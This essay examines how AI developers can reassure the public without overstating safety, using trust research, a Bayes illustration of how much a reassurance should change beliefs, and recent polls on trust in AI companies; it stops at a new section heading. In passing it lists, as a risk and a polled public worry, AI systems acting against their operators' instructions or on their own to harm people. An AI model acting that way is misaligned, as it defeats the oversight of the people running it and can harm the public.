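# Reassuring the public about AI risks without overstating safety: communication strategies and the evidence on trust in AI developers

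## How people judge a safety claim they cannot check

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and release AI models. They want the public to feel safe about AI, and so do governments that hope their citizens and businesses will adopt it. The risks include bad medical advice, help for hackers, and AI systems that act against the instructions of the people running them. Reassuring people is fine when a risk really is small. But the evidence that AI systems are safe is partial, and it goes out of date quickly because a new model can behave differently from the one before it. A developer or minister can therefore make people feel safer than the evidence justifies without telling a lie.

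Much of what a developer knows about a model's safety comes from safety evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might ask it for help with a cyberattack and count how often it complies. Developers publish some of the results in safety documents: system cards, which describe a particular model; risk reports; and safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. These documents also describe the company's safety measures, which are anything it does to lower the risk, such as extra training or limits on who may use the model. Some developers also let outside bodies, called independent assessors, examine the models or the company's claims about them, usually with whatever access the developer agrees to give.

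Hardly anyone outside an AI company can repeat its safety tests. A user can chat with a model for a year without making the rare request on which its safeguards fail, and no user can see a test that the company ran but left out of its report. So people judge the speaker instead. Eiser and White's *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006) compares this to deciding whether to take an umbrella in April. Someone who cannot tell from the sky whether it will rain turns on the forecast, and then has to judge whether the forecaster knows more than they do and will say what he or she really believes. *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), by a committee of the US National Academies, describes a similar habit. When people, including scientists outside their own fields, face a mass of complex and sometimes contradictory information, some check whether it fits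 what they already think, and some rely on another person's evaluation of it.

### Trust, and whether anyone deserves it

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on someone whose conduct they cannot fully check. Similarly, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the source of this definition, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Trustworthiness is whether the other party is in fact competent, honest and well-intentioned.

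People can mistake cooperation or predictability for trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative, or when an outside power would punish a betrayal, so heavy use of a chatbot is weak evidence that its users trust the company behind it. Predictability is not enough for trust either, because an employee may know for certain that the boss will punish whoever brings bad news, and will keep quiet for that reason.

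In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to place trust well and to refuse it well. She has objected for years to the idea that society needs "more trust", which she calls "not an intelligent aim in this life". Her example is the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings and were ruined. O'Neill (2013), in *How to trust intelligently*, adds that trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the particular matter at hand. You might sensibly trust a developer to keep a service running and still doubt its account of what its next model could do.

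In a lecture text hosted by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill argues that checks cannot make trust unnecessary, because every guarantee is incomplete. We would not have to trust anyone if we had proof, but whoever does the checking must also be checked. Outside checks are still useful, she explains in a Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, because a good audit can show whether someone is trustworthy and so give people a reason to trust or refuse. She also notes that misplaced trust is worth nothing to the person who places it, though it can be worth a lot to a swindler.

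Calibrated trust is trust that matches the evidence of trustworthiness. An overstated reassurance is a statement that leaves its audience more confident of safety than the evidence justifies, even if each sentence in it is true. Suppose a company announces that its new model refused every request for help with making a weapon, but the testers used only single short messages in English. The announcement is accurate, but many listeners will conclude that the model cannot give such help to anyone, and the tests provide little evidence for that. People can also trust too little, as when they dismiss a safety measure that works. O'Neill wants people to mistrust where mistrust is deserved, which rules out both blanket suspicion and blanket faith.

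### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Researchers have proposed long lists of qualities that people might judge a speaker on, with as many as ten in a single theory. Mayer and colleagues reviewed these lists and reduced them to three grounds of trust.

*Ability* is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant engineer may be someone you would never send to talk to an important customer. *Integrity* is holding to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. People look for it in past consistency, in what others report, and in whether actions match words. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would not count as having integrity unless you shared that principle. *Benevolence* is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit in it.

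Ability, integrity and benevolence can each be missing while the other two are present. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor at work. A skilled and honest mentor who does not care about you may use what you confess about your mistakes for the good of the company. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works may damage your career by telling the wrong person. For an AI developer, the corresponding questions would be whether it could detect a dangerous flaw in its model, whether it would tell anyone, and whether it would delay a profitable release to protect the public. Test scores mostly help answer the first question.

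The 1995 paper theorises about one individual's trust in another inside an organisation, so applying it to the public's trust in a company is an extrapolation. Still, research on risk has produced nearly the same list. Eiser and White report that studies of trust in people who manage or communicate risks tend to find two or three underlying dimensions, which one research team named as knowledge and expertise, openness and honesty, and care and concern. In Eiser and White's own two postal surveys, about mobile phones and about building on old industrial land, scientists and medics scored high on trust, while business and government scored lower. People generally credit both doctors and industry representatives with knowing about the risks, but they doubt whether industry acts in the public interest and speaks openly.

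If that carries over to AI, a developer that responds to distrust by showing how capable its safety team is addresses what people probably doubted least. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people have much evidence about the other party's benevolence. Most people never get past that stage with an AI company, so their trust may continue to depend largely on its record of honesty.

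### Why explaining more did not cure distrust

For a long time, scientists and officials believed that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, and that explaining it would win their trust. Critics named this view the "deficit model", after the public's supposed deficit of knowledge.

*What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (Bauer, Allum and Miller, 2007) traces the history of research on public understanding of science (PUS). From the 1960s, researchers measured scientific literacy with quiz items such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. After an influential Royal Society report in 1985, concern shifted from the public's ignorance to its attitudes, on the assumption, as Bauer and colleagues put it, that "the more you know, the more you love it". Surveys found a small positive correlation between knowledge and favourable attitudes to science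 in general, but on controversial subjects the correlation tended to be lower or zero. Well-informed people also varied more in their opinions than others did. Knowledge seems to make attitudes, whether favourable or unfavourable, harder to change. So teaching people about AI could produce better-informed critics as easily as supporters.

In *Public understanding of science*, the physicist Ziman (1991) concluded from a British research programme that ignorance alone could not explain the results, because the importance of formal scientific knowledge in any real situation depended on many other things. The sociologist Brian Wynne's criticism was harsher. According to Bauer and colleagues, he argued that experts who assume the public is ignorant do not trust it, and that the public notices and distrusts them in return. The experts then take negative attitudes in the next survey as confirmation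 of their original assumption.

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes the history of risk communication as a series of stages, each of which practitioners had to master before they learned its limits. According to a summary on the website Focus on Floods, practitioners began by getting the numbers right, then told people the numbers, then explained what the numbers meant. When this proved insufficient, they pointed out that people had accepted similar risks before, and that this one was a good deal for them. Later they tried treating people nicely, and finally making them partners. Fischhoff called the mistakes along the way natural and even intelligent, and warned that newcomers would be tempted to repeat them. Much of AI companies' communication could be placed in the first few stages.

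Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people invented news stories about a hazard and varied how the responsible agency behaved. In two of their three experiments, readers rated the risk as greater when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy than when it did not. The amount of technical detail made very little difference. Readers apparently used the agency's conduct as evidence about the danger, which is reasonable when you cannot measure the danger yourself.

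*New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (US National Academies, 2016) says that the deficit model "is wrong". That is a fair verdict on the model as a cure for distrust, but knowledge still matters. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested the deficit model and its rivals on the same survey data and found that knowledge was clearly important to attitudes, in combination with other factors. Detailed safety documents can also do some good even if the public never opens them, because journalists, academics and regulators read them, and many people take their cue from someone who has.

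### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

If conduct matters more than explanation, how much does a single good or bad act change trust? The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), which drew on a survey about 45 invented news events at a nuclear power plant. Some events reflected well on the plant (it keeps good records, it trains employees carefully) and others reflected badly on it (its records are poor, officials lied to the government). Respondents rated each event as if it were the only one, saying whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management and by how much, according to the archive entry for the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*.

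Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Slovic had reported only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers, but Eiser and White found the same gap in the full data, in which answers ran from −7 to +7. The average bad event lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good one raised it by 3.07. Slovic named this the asymmetry principle: trust builds slowly, and one mishap or mistake can destroy it instantly. One reason he gave was that bad events, such as accidents or lies, tend to be visible and definite, whereas good ones are harder to pick out. For example, it is unclear how many good events a day of normal reactor operation contains. Another reason was that people pay more attention to bad news in general.

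Among the good events, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust most, and contributions to local charities raised it least. Among the bad ones, a serious accident that the staff brought under control reduced trust relatively little, while falsified records and a cover-up were among the events that reduced it most. Respondents seem to have cared more about dishonesty than about the problems themselves.

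Conchie and Burns (2008) found the same asymmetry when they surveyed 393 student nurses for *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*. Open communication about risks at work raised trust less than its absence lowered it. Researchers have since found an asymmetry with messages about AI, but they dispute the explanation. Slovic's respondents were judging nuclear power, which many people already disliked. Perhaps bad news affected their trust more because it agreed with what they already thought, and good news would have the larger effect for an industry with a better reputation.

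White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, attributed the same 12 events to either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news about nuclear power lowered trust more than good news raised it, while the reverse was true for pharmaceuticals. White, Pahl and colleagues (2003), in *Trust in Risky Messages*, got a similar result in two experiments on food additives, with 235 and 252 participants. Only people who already disliked additives distrusted the reassuring messages. When the additive was a vitamin, people had more confidence in whichever message matched their view of it.

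The same pattern appeared after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Eiser and two colleagues happened to have sent out a survey about nuclear power shortly before it, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opinion had moved modestly against nuclear power, but people's earlier views still strongly predicted their later ones. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who distrusted an industry at the outset trusted it less than others did, whether the news that followed was good or bad.

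Prior attitudes do not explain everything, though. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with firm views for or against it interpreted news about it to fit those views, but bad news still outweighed good among people in the middle. This middle group probably matters most to a developer because its members have not made up their minds, and Slovic's warning seems to hold for them.

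The type of good news also matters. When White and Eiser sorted Slovic's 45 items into single events and standing policies, good policies raised trust by 3.64 points and good events by 2.50. In their follow-up study with new items about nuclear power, good policies raised trust almost exactly as much as bad policies lowered it. A binding rule covers many future occasions rather than just one. On this evidence, a developer would gain more from a standing commitment to publish failed tests than from announcing that its latest test went well.

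All of these experiments measured what people said about imagined events, one at a time, so they cannot show how long a change in trust would last. The direction of causation is also uncertain. In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), Frewer and co-authors found that people's attitudes to the food determined how far they trusted the source of the information, whereas the usual theory is that trust in the source shapes attitudes. If the same is true of AI, some of what looks like distrust of developers is dislike of the technology, and better conduct by developers would only partly remove that distrust.

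### How much should a reassurance change your mind?

The studies so far describe how people react. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can suggest how much a reassurance should change their beliefs. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for any AI developer.

Suppose a listener is 50% confident that an AI system is sound, meaning that it has no serious hidden flaw. The developer then says "safe". What this is worth depends on two rates: how often the developer says "safe" about sound systems, and how often it says the same about unsound ones. The rule is:

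P(sound, given "safe") = P("safe" if sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P("safe" if sound) × P(sound) + P("safe" if unsound) × P(unsound)]

Suppose 100 of 200 systems are sound, and a developer who reassures almost by habit calls 98 of the sound systems and 80 of the unsound ones "safe". Of the 178 systems called safe, 98 are sound, or about 55%. The listener already put the chance that a system was sound at 50%, so the reassurance raises that estimate by only about five percentage points. The table adds two other speakers and also shows the listener's estimate if the speaker gives a warning instead.

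| Speaker | Says "safe" if sound | Says "safe" if unsound | Confidence after "safe" | Confidence after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who reassures by habit | 98% | 80% | 55% | 9% |
| Independent assessor | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Developer who usually admits failures | 98% | 20% | 83% | 2% |

The two developers say the same things about sound systems, so the difference between 55% and 83% comes entirely from what they say about unsound ones. A record of admitting failures makes later reassurance informative because "safe" is good evidence only if the speaker would probably have said something else about an unsound system. The assessor does well despite wrongly failing one sound system in ten. Its independence helps only so far as it keeps down the share of unsound systems it passes, which here is 20%. An assessor who passed 80% of them would be no more informative than the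 habitual reassurer.

The figures also define calibrated trust. A listener who is 80% confident in a system's safety after hearing the habitual reassurer is about 25 points too confident, even if that system is in fact safe.

In the last column, the habitual reassurer's "safe" raises the listener's confidence in safety by 5 points, while its warning lowers it by 41, because a speaker who rarely admits a problem is believed when admitting one. A rational listener with no bias towards bad news would therefore still respond far more to this speaker's warnings than to its reassurances. This may explain some of the public's greater readiness to believe bad news, though it cannot directly account for Slovic's results, since his respondents were reacting to events at the plant and not to statements by its managers.

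Experiments in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) come close to testing whether real people give credit for candour. They described managers who had correctly or wrongly judged a situation to be dangerous or safe, and who had then been open about it or kept it quiet. In the nuclear version, openness raised trust slightly on average (by 0.22 points) and secrecy lowered it (by 0.80). Trust fell by far the most when managers hid a danger they had missed. It fell much less when they admitted that they had wrongly ignored corrosion in a tank and that a toxic release had followed. Openly reporting a false alarm raised trust, even though the managers had been wrong. This makes some sense in terms of the table, because a false alarm shows that these managers do not say "safe" whatever happens. It presumably works only once or twice, and White and Eiser themselves mention the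 boy who cried wolf.

In the same research, when one doctor wrongly judged a situation safe, participants lost some trust in doctors generally. If the same is true of AI companies, a candid company can lose trust because of a careless competitor's mistakes.

The calculation treats a system as either sound or unsound, though it may be safe for most uses and dangerous for a few. It also considers each statement separately. If the developer and the assessor independently judged the system sound, their statements together would raise the listener's confidence that it is sound to about 85%. The increase would be smaller if the assessor relied on the developer's own test results.

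The larger problem is that listeners need to know how often a developer calls unsound systems "safe", and they usually cannot find out. Someone would have to identify which systems were unsound, and a hidden flaw may take years to surface, if it ever does. When a developer has never announced a problem, outsiders cannot tell whether it has built only good systems or says "safe" about everything. Admissions help to distinguish the two only if they concern serious failures, because a company could admit to many trivial faults and say nothing about the serious one.

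Real listeners may not reason this way. In White and Eiser's experiments, whether the managers' judgement had been correct made surprisingly little difference to trust, though it should matter to anyone tracking error rates. People also guess the unknown rates from how they already feel about the industry. Someone convinced that AI companies would call anything safe has in effect set both rates at 100%, so the announcement will not change how worried they are.

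## Surveys of trust in AI developers

Most Americans say they have little or no trust in AI companies. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked a national sample of adults how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. Three percent said a lot and 21% said some (24% combined), while 29% said not so much and 45% said none at all (74% combined). Pollsters ask about trust in the companies, but not how often people think a company would call an unsafe system safe.

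### The level of trust

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

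One reason to be careful with these numbers is that Anthropic is an interested party. The finding that hardly anyone trusts its industry is unflattering, but the same announcement promotes Anthropic's policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety tests, and those proposals are easier to argue for if the public wants AI companies held to account.

The other reason is that people choose to join YouGov's panel, whereas a probability sample is drawn at random from the population. YouGov set quotas and weighted the answers so that the sample matched the country on age, gender, education and race, but weighting cannot fully correct for whatever makes people sign up to answer surveys online. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. If panel members are more comfortable with technology than other people, the true figure could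 be well below 15%, even with 52,000 responses.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excludes opt-in polls from his comparison of AI surveys. To show how such polls can go wrong, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Careless or insincere answers distort results most when few people sincerely hold a view, which is close to the case for trust in AI companies.

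In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Of these, 2% said a great deal, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none. In November 2026, Pew asked about the leaders of technology companies in general, and 33% of adults had confidence in them to act in the public's interests, the lowest share for any group in the survey (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of adults trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, but this figure covers businesses of every kind, whether or not they make AI models.

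| Survey | Trusted party and task | Date | Sample | Share who trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI companies, to make decisions about AI | Nov–Dec 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16+, opt-in panel | 15% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Leaders of AI companies, no task named | Sept 2026 | US adults, probability sample | 24% |
| Gallup | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | May 2026 | 3,270 adults, probability sample | 27% |
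| Pew Research Center | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | Feb 2026 | 5,119 adults, probability sample | 33% |
| Ludwig | Tech company leaders, to act in the public's interests | Nov 2026 | US adults | 33% |

Trust is low in all of the surveys, but the highest figure is more than double the lowest. The surveys also differ on whether Americans trust AI companies or the government less. AI companies came below the federal government in Anthropic's survey, while in Pew's, 33% had at least some confidence in companies and 25% had as much in the government to regulate AI effectively. The wording probably explains part of this. Anthropic's question was about who should have power over AI, and someone could think a company capable of building AI responsibly without wanting it to make the decisions. The answer options also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from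 them and how much from what the questions asked about.

Most of the trust these surveys find is also weak. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of respondents expressed trust, but 21% said "some" and 3% expressed strong trust. In Pew's, the total was 33%, with 25% saying "some" and 8% expressing strong trust. Someone with "some" trust may be open to a safety claim, but I would not expect that person to accept it on the company's word, and a press office that quotes the larger number should not expect it either.

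### Worry, dislike and distrust

Polls often measure attitudes close to trust but are reported as measuring trust itself. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of adults said in September that they were worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The question is relevant because it concerns the companies' conduct, but it names a failing and asks whether people are worried about it, so it probably got more agreement than a neutral question would have.

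CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want development to slow down but not stop. People can have these worries without distrusting AI developers, since someone who thinks a company is honest and careful may still fear what a criminal will do with its product. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves.

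British opinion is negative too. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, from about the start of October 2026, most Britons think badly of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five are not fans. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* adds that 41% of the public are afraid of AI and 24% think it is positive for humanity. Rankings depend heavily on which groups a survey includes. AI firms are more popular than tobacco firms in YouGov's comparison, while tech leaders came last among the groups Pew chose.

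Few of these questions separate ability, integrity and benevolence, the three grounds of trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed. YouGov's single-question polls come closer. In *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), YouGov asked Britons on 25 September about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent their use for hacking confidential data. This question is about ability, though it combines two abilities. In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked Americans on 13 November about the leaders of major AI companies, without mentioning a specific task. Someone who thinks the companies could control their models but would lie about a failure should give opposite answers to the two questions. An earlier British poll of 5,697 adults, YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies*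 (2025), measured whether people like the companies that create AI models. A developer that wanted to know what to fix would need the same people to answer all of these questions.

### What a middle answer changes

Many more surveys cover AI in general than its developers, and Roser's comparison of five of them shows how much the wording matters. All five used probability samples of US adults and found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap varied a lot, mostly because the surveys offered different answer options. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup also offers a middle answer, but Quinnipiac does not. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, uses a five-point scale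 with "equal" in the middle.

| Survey (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Roser, on Quinnipiac's March poll | More harm or more good | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |

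Gallup and Quinnipiac are the most useful polls to compare because both ask about harm and good. In the poll without a middle answer, negative views outnumbered positive ones by about 1.6 to one. In the poll with a middle answer, the ratio was more than four to one, even though a smaller share of people were negative. Many people who lean slightly positive when they have to choose seem to have picked the middle answer. The comparison is rough because one poll was by telephone and the other online, and Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives.

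People on either side of the debate can quote Gallup accurately to support their case. A company could report that only 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, while a critic could report that only 9% think it does more good than harm. In the fifth survey in Roser's comparison, by Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, strong opinions were mostly negative, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and 2% calling it extremely good.

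GovAI, a research group on AI governance, reviewed British and American surveys in *What does the public think about AI?* and reached a more cautious conclusion than Roser. It found that the public may be more concerned than optimistic, but that results vary between surveys and many people hold positive and negative views at once. I think the two accounts are compatible, because Roser compares the two ends of the scale, while GovAI gives more weight to the people in between, who are the majority in Gallup's survey.

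### Has opinion got worse?

Roser notes that in 2021, Pew found about two people more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited, and that by June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. That sounds like five years of steady decline, but the yearly figures look different. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the whole series:

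| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned per excited person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |

Nearly all of the change happened between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 probably contributed, though the survey data can't establish why people changed their minds. Since 2023, concern has stayed within two points. Small shifts in opinion change the ratio a lot because so few people are mainly excited. If one more person in a hundred had chosen "excited" in 2026, the ratio would have been 5.2 rather than 5.8. The 2021 question was also worded slightly differently, with a short definition of AI at the start.

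Gallup found a recovery in attitudes toward AI between 2023 and 2025 that is hardly visible in Pew's data. The share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved for two years, then fell from 31% to 27%, which is still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Perhaps people came to think AI was less harmful than they had feared but stayed uneasy about having more of it around. These are different questions, and the answers need not move together.

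The evidence for 2026 alone is mixed. Besides the fall Gallup found, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier, but a rise that small could be chance. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October. More of them than before worried that AI was moving too fast, and expectations about its effects on the environment and schools had become sharply worse.

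The Annenberg survey, by contrast, found no clear change between the spring and the summer. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. This survey has an advantage over the others because 1,241 people answered it both times, and their answers didn't shift much on average either. However, opposition to new data centres near their homes rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months. People can evidently turn against something specific that AI companies do without changing their view of AI.

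In the repeat interviews, the correlation between people's spring and summer answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. These are real attitudes, but many people gave a different answer the second time. If a company's trust score moves by two or three points after a campaign, the change may be noise.

Trust has declined most clearly among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Annenberg's youngest group became slightly less negative between spring and summer, but it included only about 200 people.

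Confidence in AI companies has barely changed. Pew found that 32% of respondents had at least some confidence in them in August 2024, and 33% did in February 2026. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) shows that a partisan gap has opened. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 53% of Republicans.

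### How people see AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national probability panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Panel members rated each group's credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct its own mistakes, and benefit to society. Overall, they viewed AI scientists most negatively.

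People rated AI researchers lower because of one part of the prudence score, the belief that their work is causing unintended consequences. Lying was not the main complaint, which suggests a different problem from the doubts about industry's openness that Eiser and White reported. If people mainly doubt that AI researchers can foresee what their inventions will do, a confident statement of safety could sound like further imprudence. Saying what remains unknown might work better, though Walter and colleagues did not test any messages.

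They also found that political ideology and media habits predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI science. Climate scientists have committed opponents whom new evidence is unlikely to persuade, and AI scientists had fewer. Pew's newer figures suggest that this advantage may be disappearing, at least for companies. The comparison is limited because "AI scientists" could include both university researchers and heads of companies, whom people may judge very differently.

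### Differences between countries

Attitudes to AI in the United States and Britain are not typical of other countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly collection of data, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from the spring of 2025. Overall, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said that such products make them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous, though optimism had grown in several European countries since 2022, by 12 percentage points in Germany and 5 in Britain.

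The survey question closest to trust in developers was whether companies that use AI will protect personal data, and 48% of respondents believed they would. Trust in governments varied more between countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore.

The surveys themselves may account for part of the differences between countries. Many items ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people in some countries are more likely to agree whatever the statement is. Online samples can also be unrepresentative where many people are offline. Stanford HAI gives the example of a 47-country survey about AI at work, in which the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians generally. The researchers who ran that survey say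 the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, so sampling probably isn't the whole explanation.

Optimism about AI products doesn't necessarily extend to AI's effects on society. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a 37-country Pew survey that found a mixture of concern and excitement about AI, along with pessimism about its effects on jobs and inequality.

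The problem a developer faces may differ from country to country. Where people already think well of AI, the greater danger may be that they trust it too much, and a message written to reassure sceptical Americans could increase that trust further.

### Trust in AI and trust in its makers

Most of the international figures so far have measured trust in the technology rather than in its developers. Researchers who study trust in AI often define it even more narrowly, as trust in a chatbot's answers.

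Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of trust in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*. They wrote 14 statements based on earlier theories, including Mayer and colleagues' theory of ability, benevolence and integrity, and had people rate them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After a pilot survey and 68 interviews, they surveyed 934 Chinese adults and looked at which answers went together. They kept ten statements, which fell into three groups.

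*Instrumental trust* is confidence that the AI is capable. *Relational trust* is the sense that it responds to you attentively and appropriately. *Transparency-grounded trust* rests on explanations, traceable sources and the chance to check what the AI says. People with higher overall trust scores knew more about AI, used it more often and used it for more things.

The sample doesn't represent China's population. Respondents were 29 on average, two-thirds had a university degree, and all came from an online survey service. The interviews took place at a single high school. The study is useful here because its scale omits privacy, copyright and whether any institution would answer for mistakes, all of which people raised in the interviews. Someone could give a chatbot the top score for skill, attentiveness and sources and still have no confidence in the company that runs it. Lai and colleagues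 also cite interviews with users of health apps, who separated confidence in an app's output from trust in the company behind it.

American behaviour supports Mayer and colleagues' warning against inferring trust from cooperation. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults used chatbots, and 42% of those users got medical advice from them. At the time, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in the companies. Some adults must therefore use chatbots despite lacking confidence in the companies, and probably many do. They may check the advice, treat it as one opinion among several, or not think about the company.

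### Why heavy users are more trusting

People who use AI a lot think better of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country and 9% expected it to benefit it. Among heavy users, 29% expected harm and 29% expected benefit. Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other people did, but they also trusted every other institution on the list more.

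Using AI may lead people to trust AI companies, in which case companies only need to get people to try the product. It is just as possible that people who trust AI companies are more likely to use AI, or that the same kind of person does both. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's daily users described themselves as early adopters of new technology, against 30% of the public. Daily users were also more trusting of governments and international bodies, so I suspect that a good part of the difference in trust existed before they used a chatbot.

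Age differences make the first reading less plausible. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society and them personally.

The trend over time also gives little support to the idea that using AI makes people trust the companies that develop it. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew that they had used a chatbot, and in February 2026, 49% said that they did, though the question had changed slightly. If use produced trust on anything like the scale of the gap between heavy users and non-users, confidence in the companies should have risen noticeably, but it rose by only one point. Bad news may have cancelled out a real effect. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use AI for a few months and others not to, then ask both groups how much they trust the companies.

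### When low trust is accurate

If all the measurement problems were solved and exactly 24% of Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies, a company might naturally see this as a communication failure. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, commented on the poll that the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI". Roser says the industry will have to take people's concerns much more seriously than it has so far to earn the public's trust.

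But the number can't show that trust is too low, because none of these surveys measures whether the companies deserve it. A sensible person dealing with the habitual reassurer in the earlier calculation might well tell a pollster that they had "not so much" trust in the company, and they would be right. If a successful advertising campaign then doubled the trust figure while the company tested its models exactly as before, the public would be worse informed.

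It is also possible that people are too suspicious. Pollsters could do more to find out by asking questions with checkable answers, such as whether a particular company has ever published the results of a test its model failed, or let outsiders examine a model before release. Comparing the answers with the record would show whether people underrate or overrate the companies, and on which points.

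It would also show who is mistaken. A national figure can look about right when half the public trusts developers too much and the other half too little. The people who trust too much probably most need to hear about a safeguard's limits.

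## Experiments with messages about AI and AI companies

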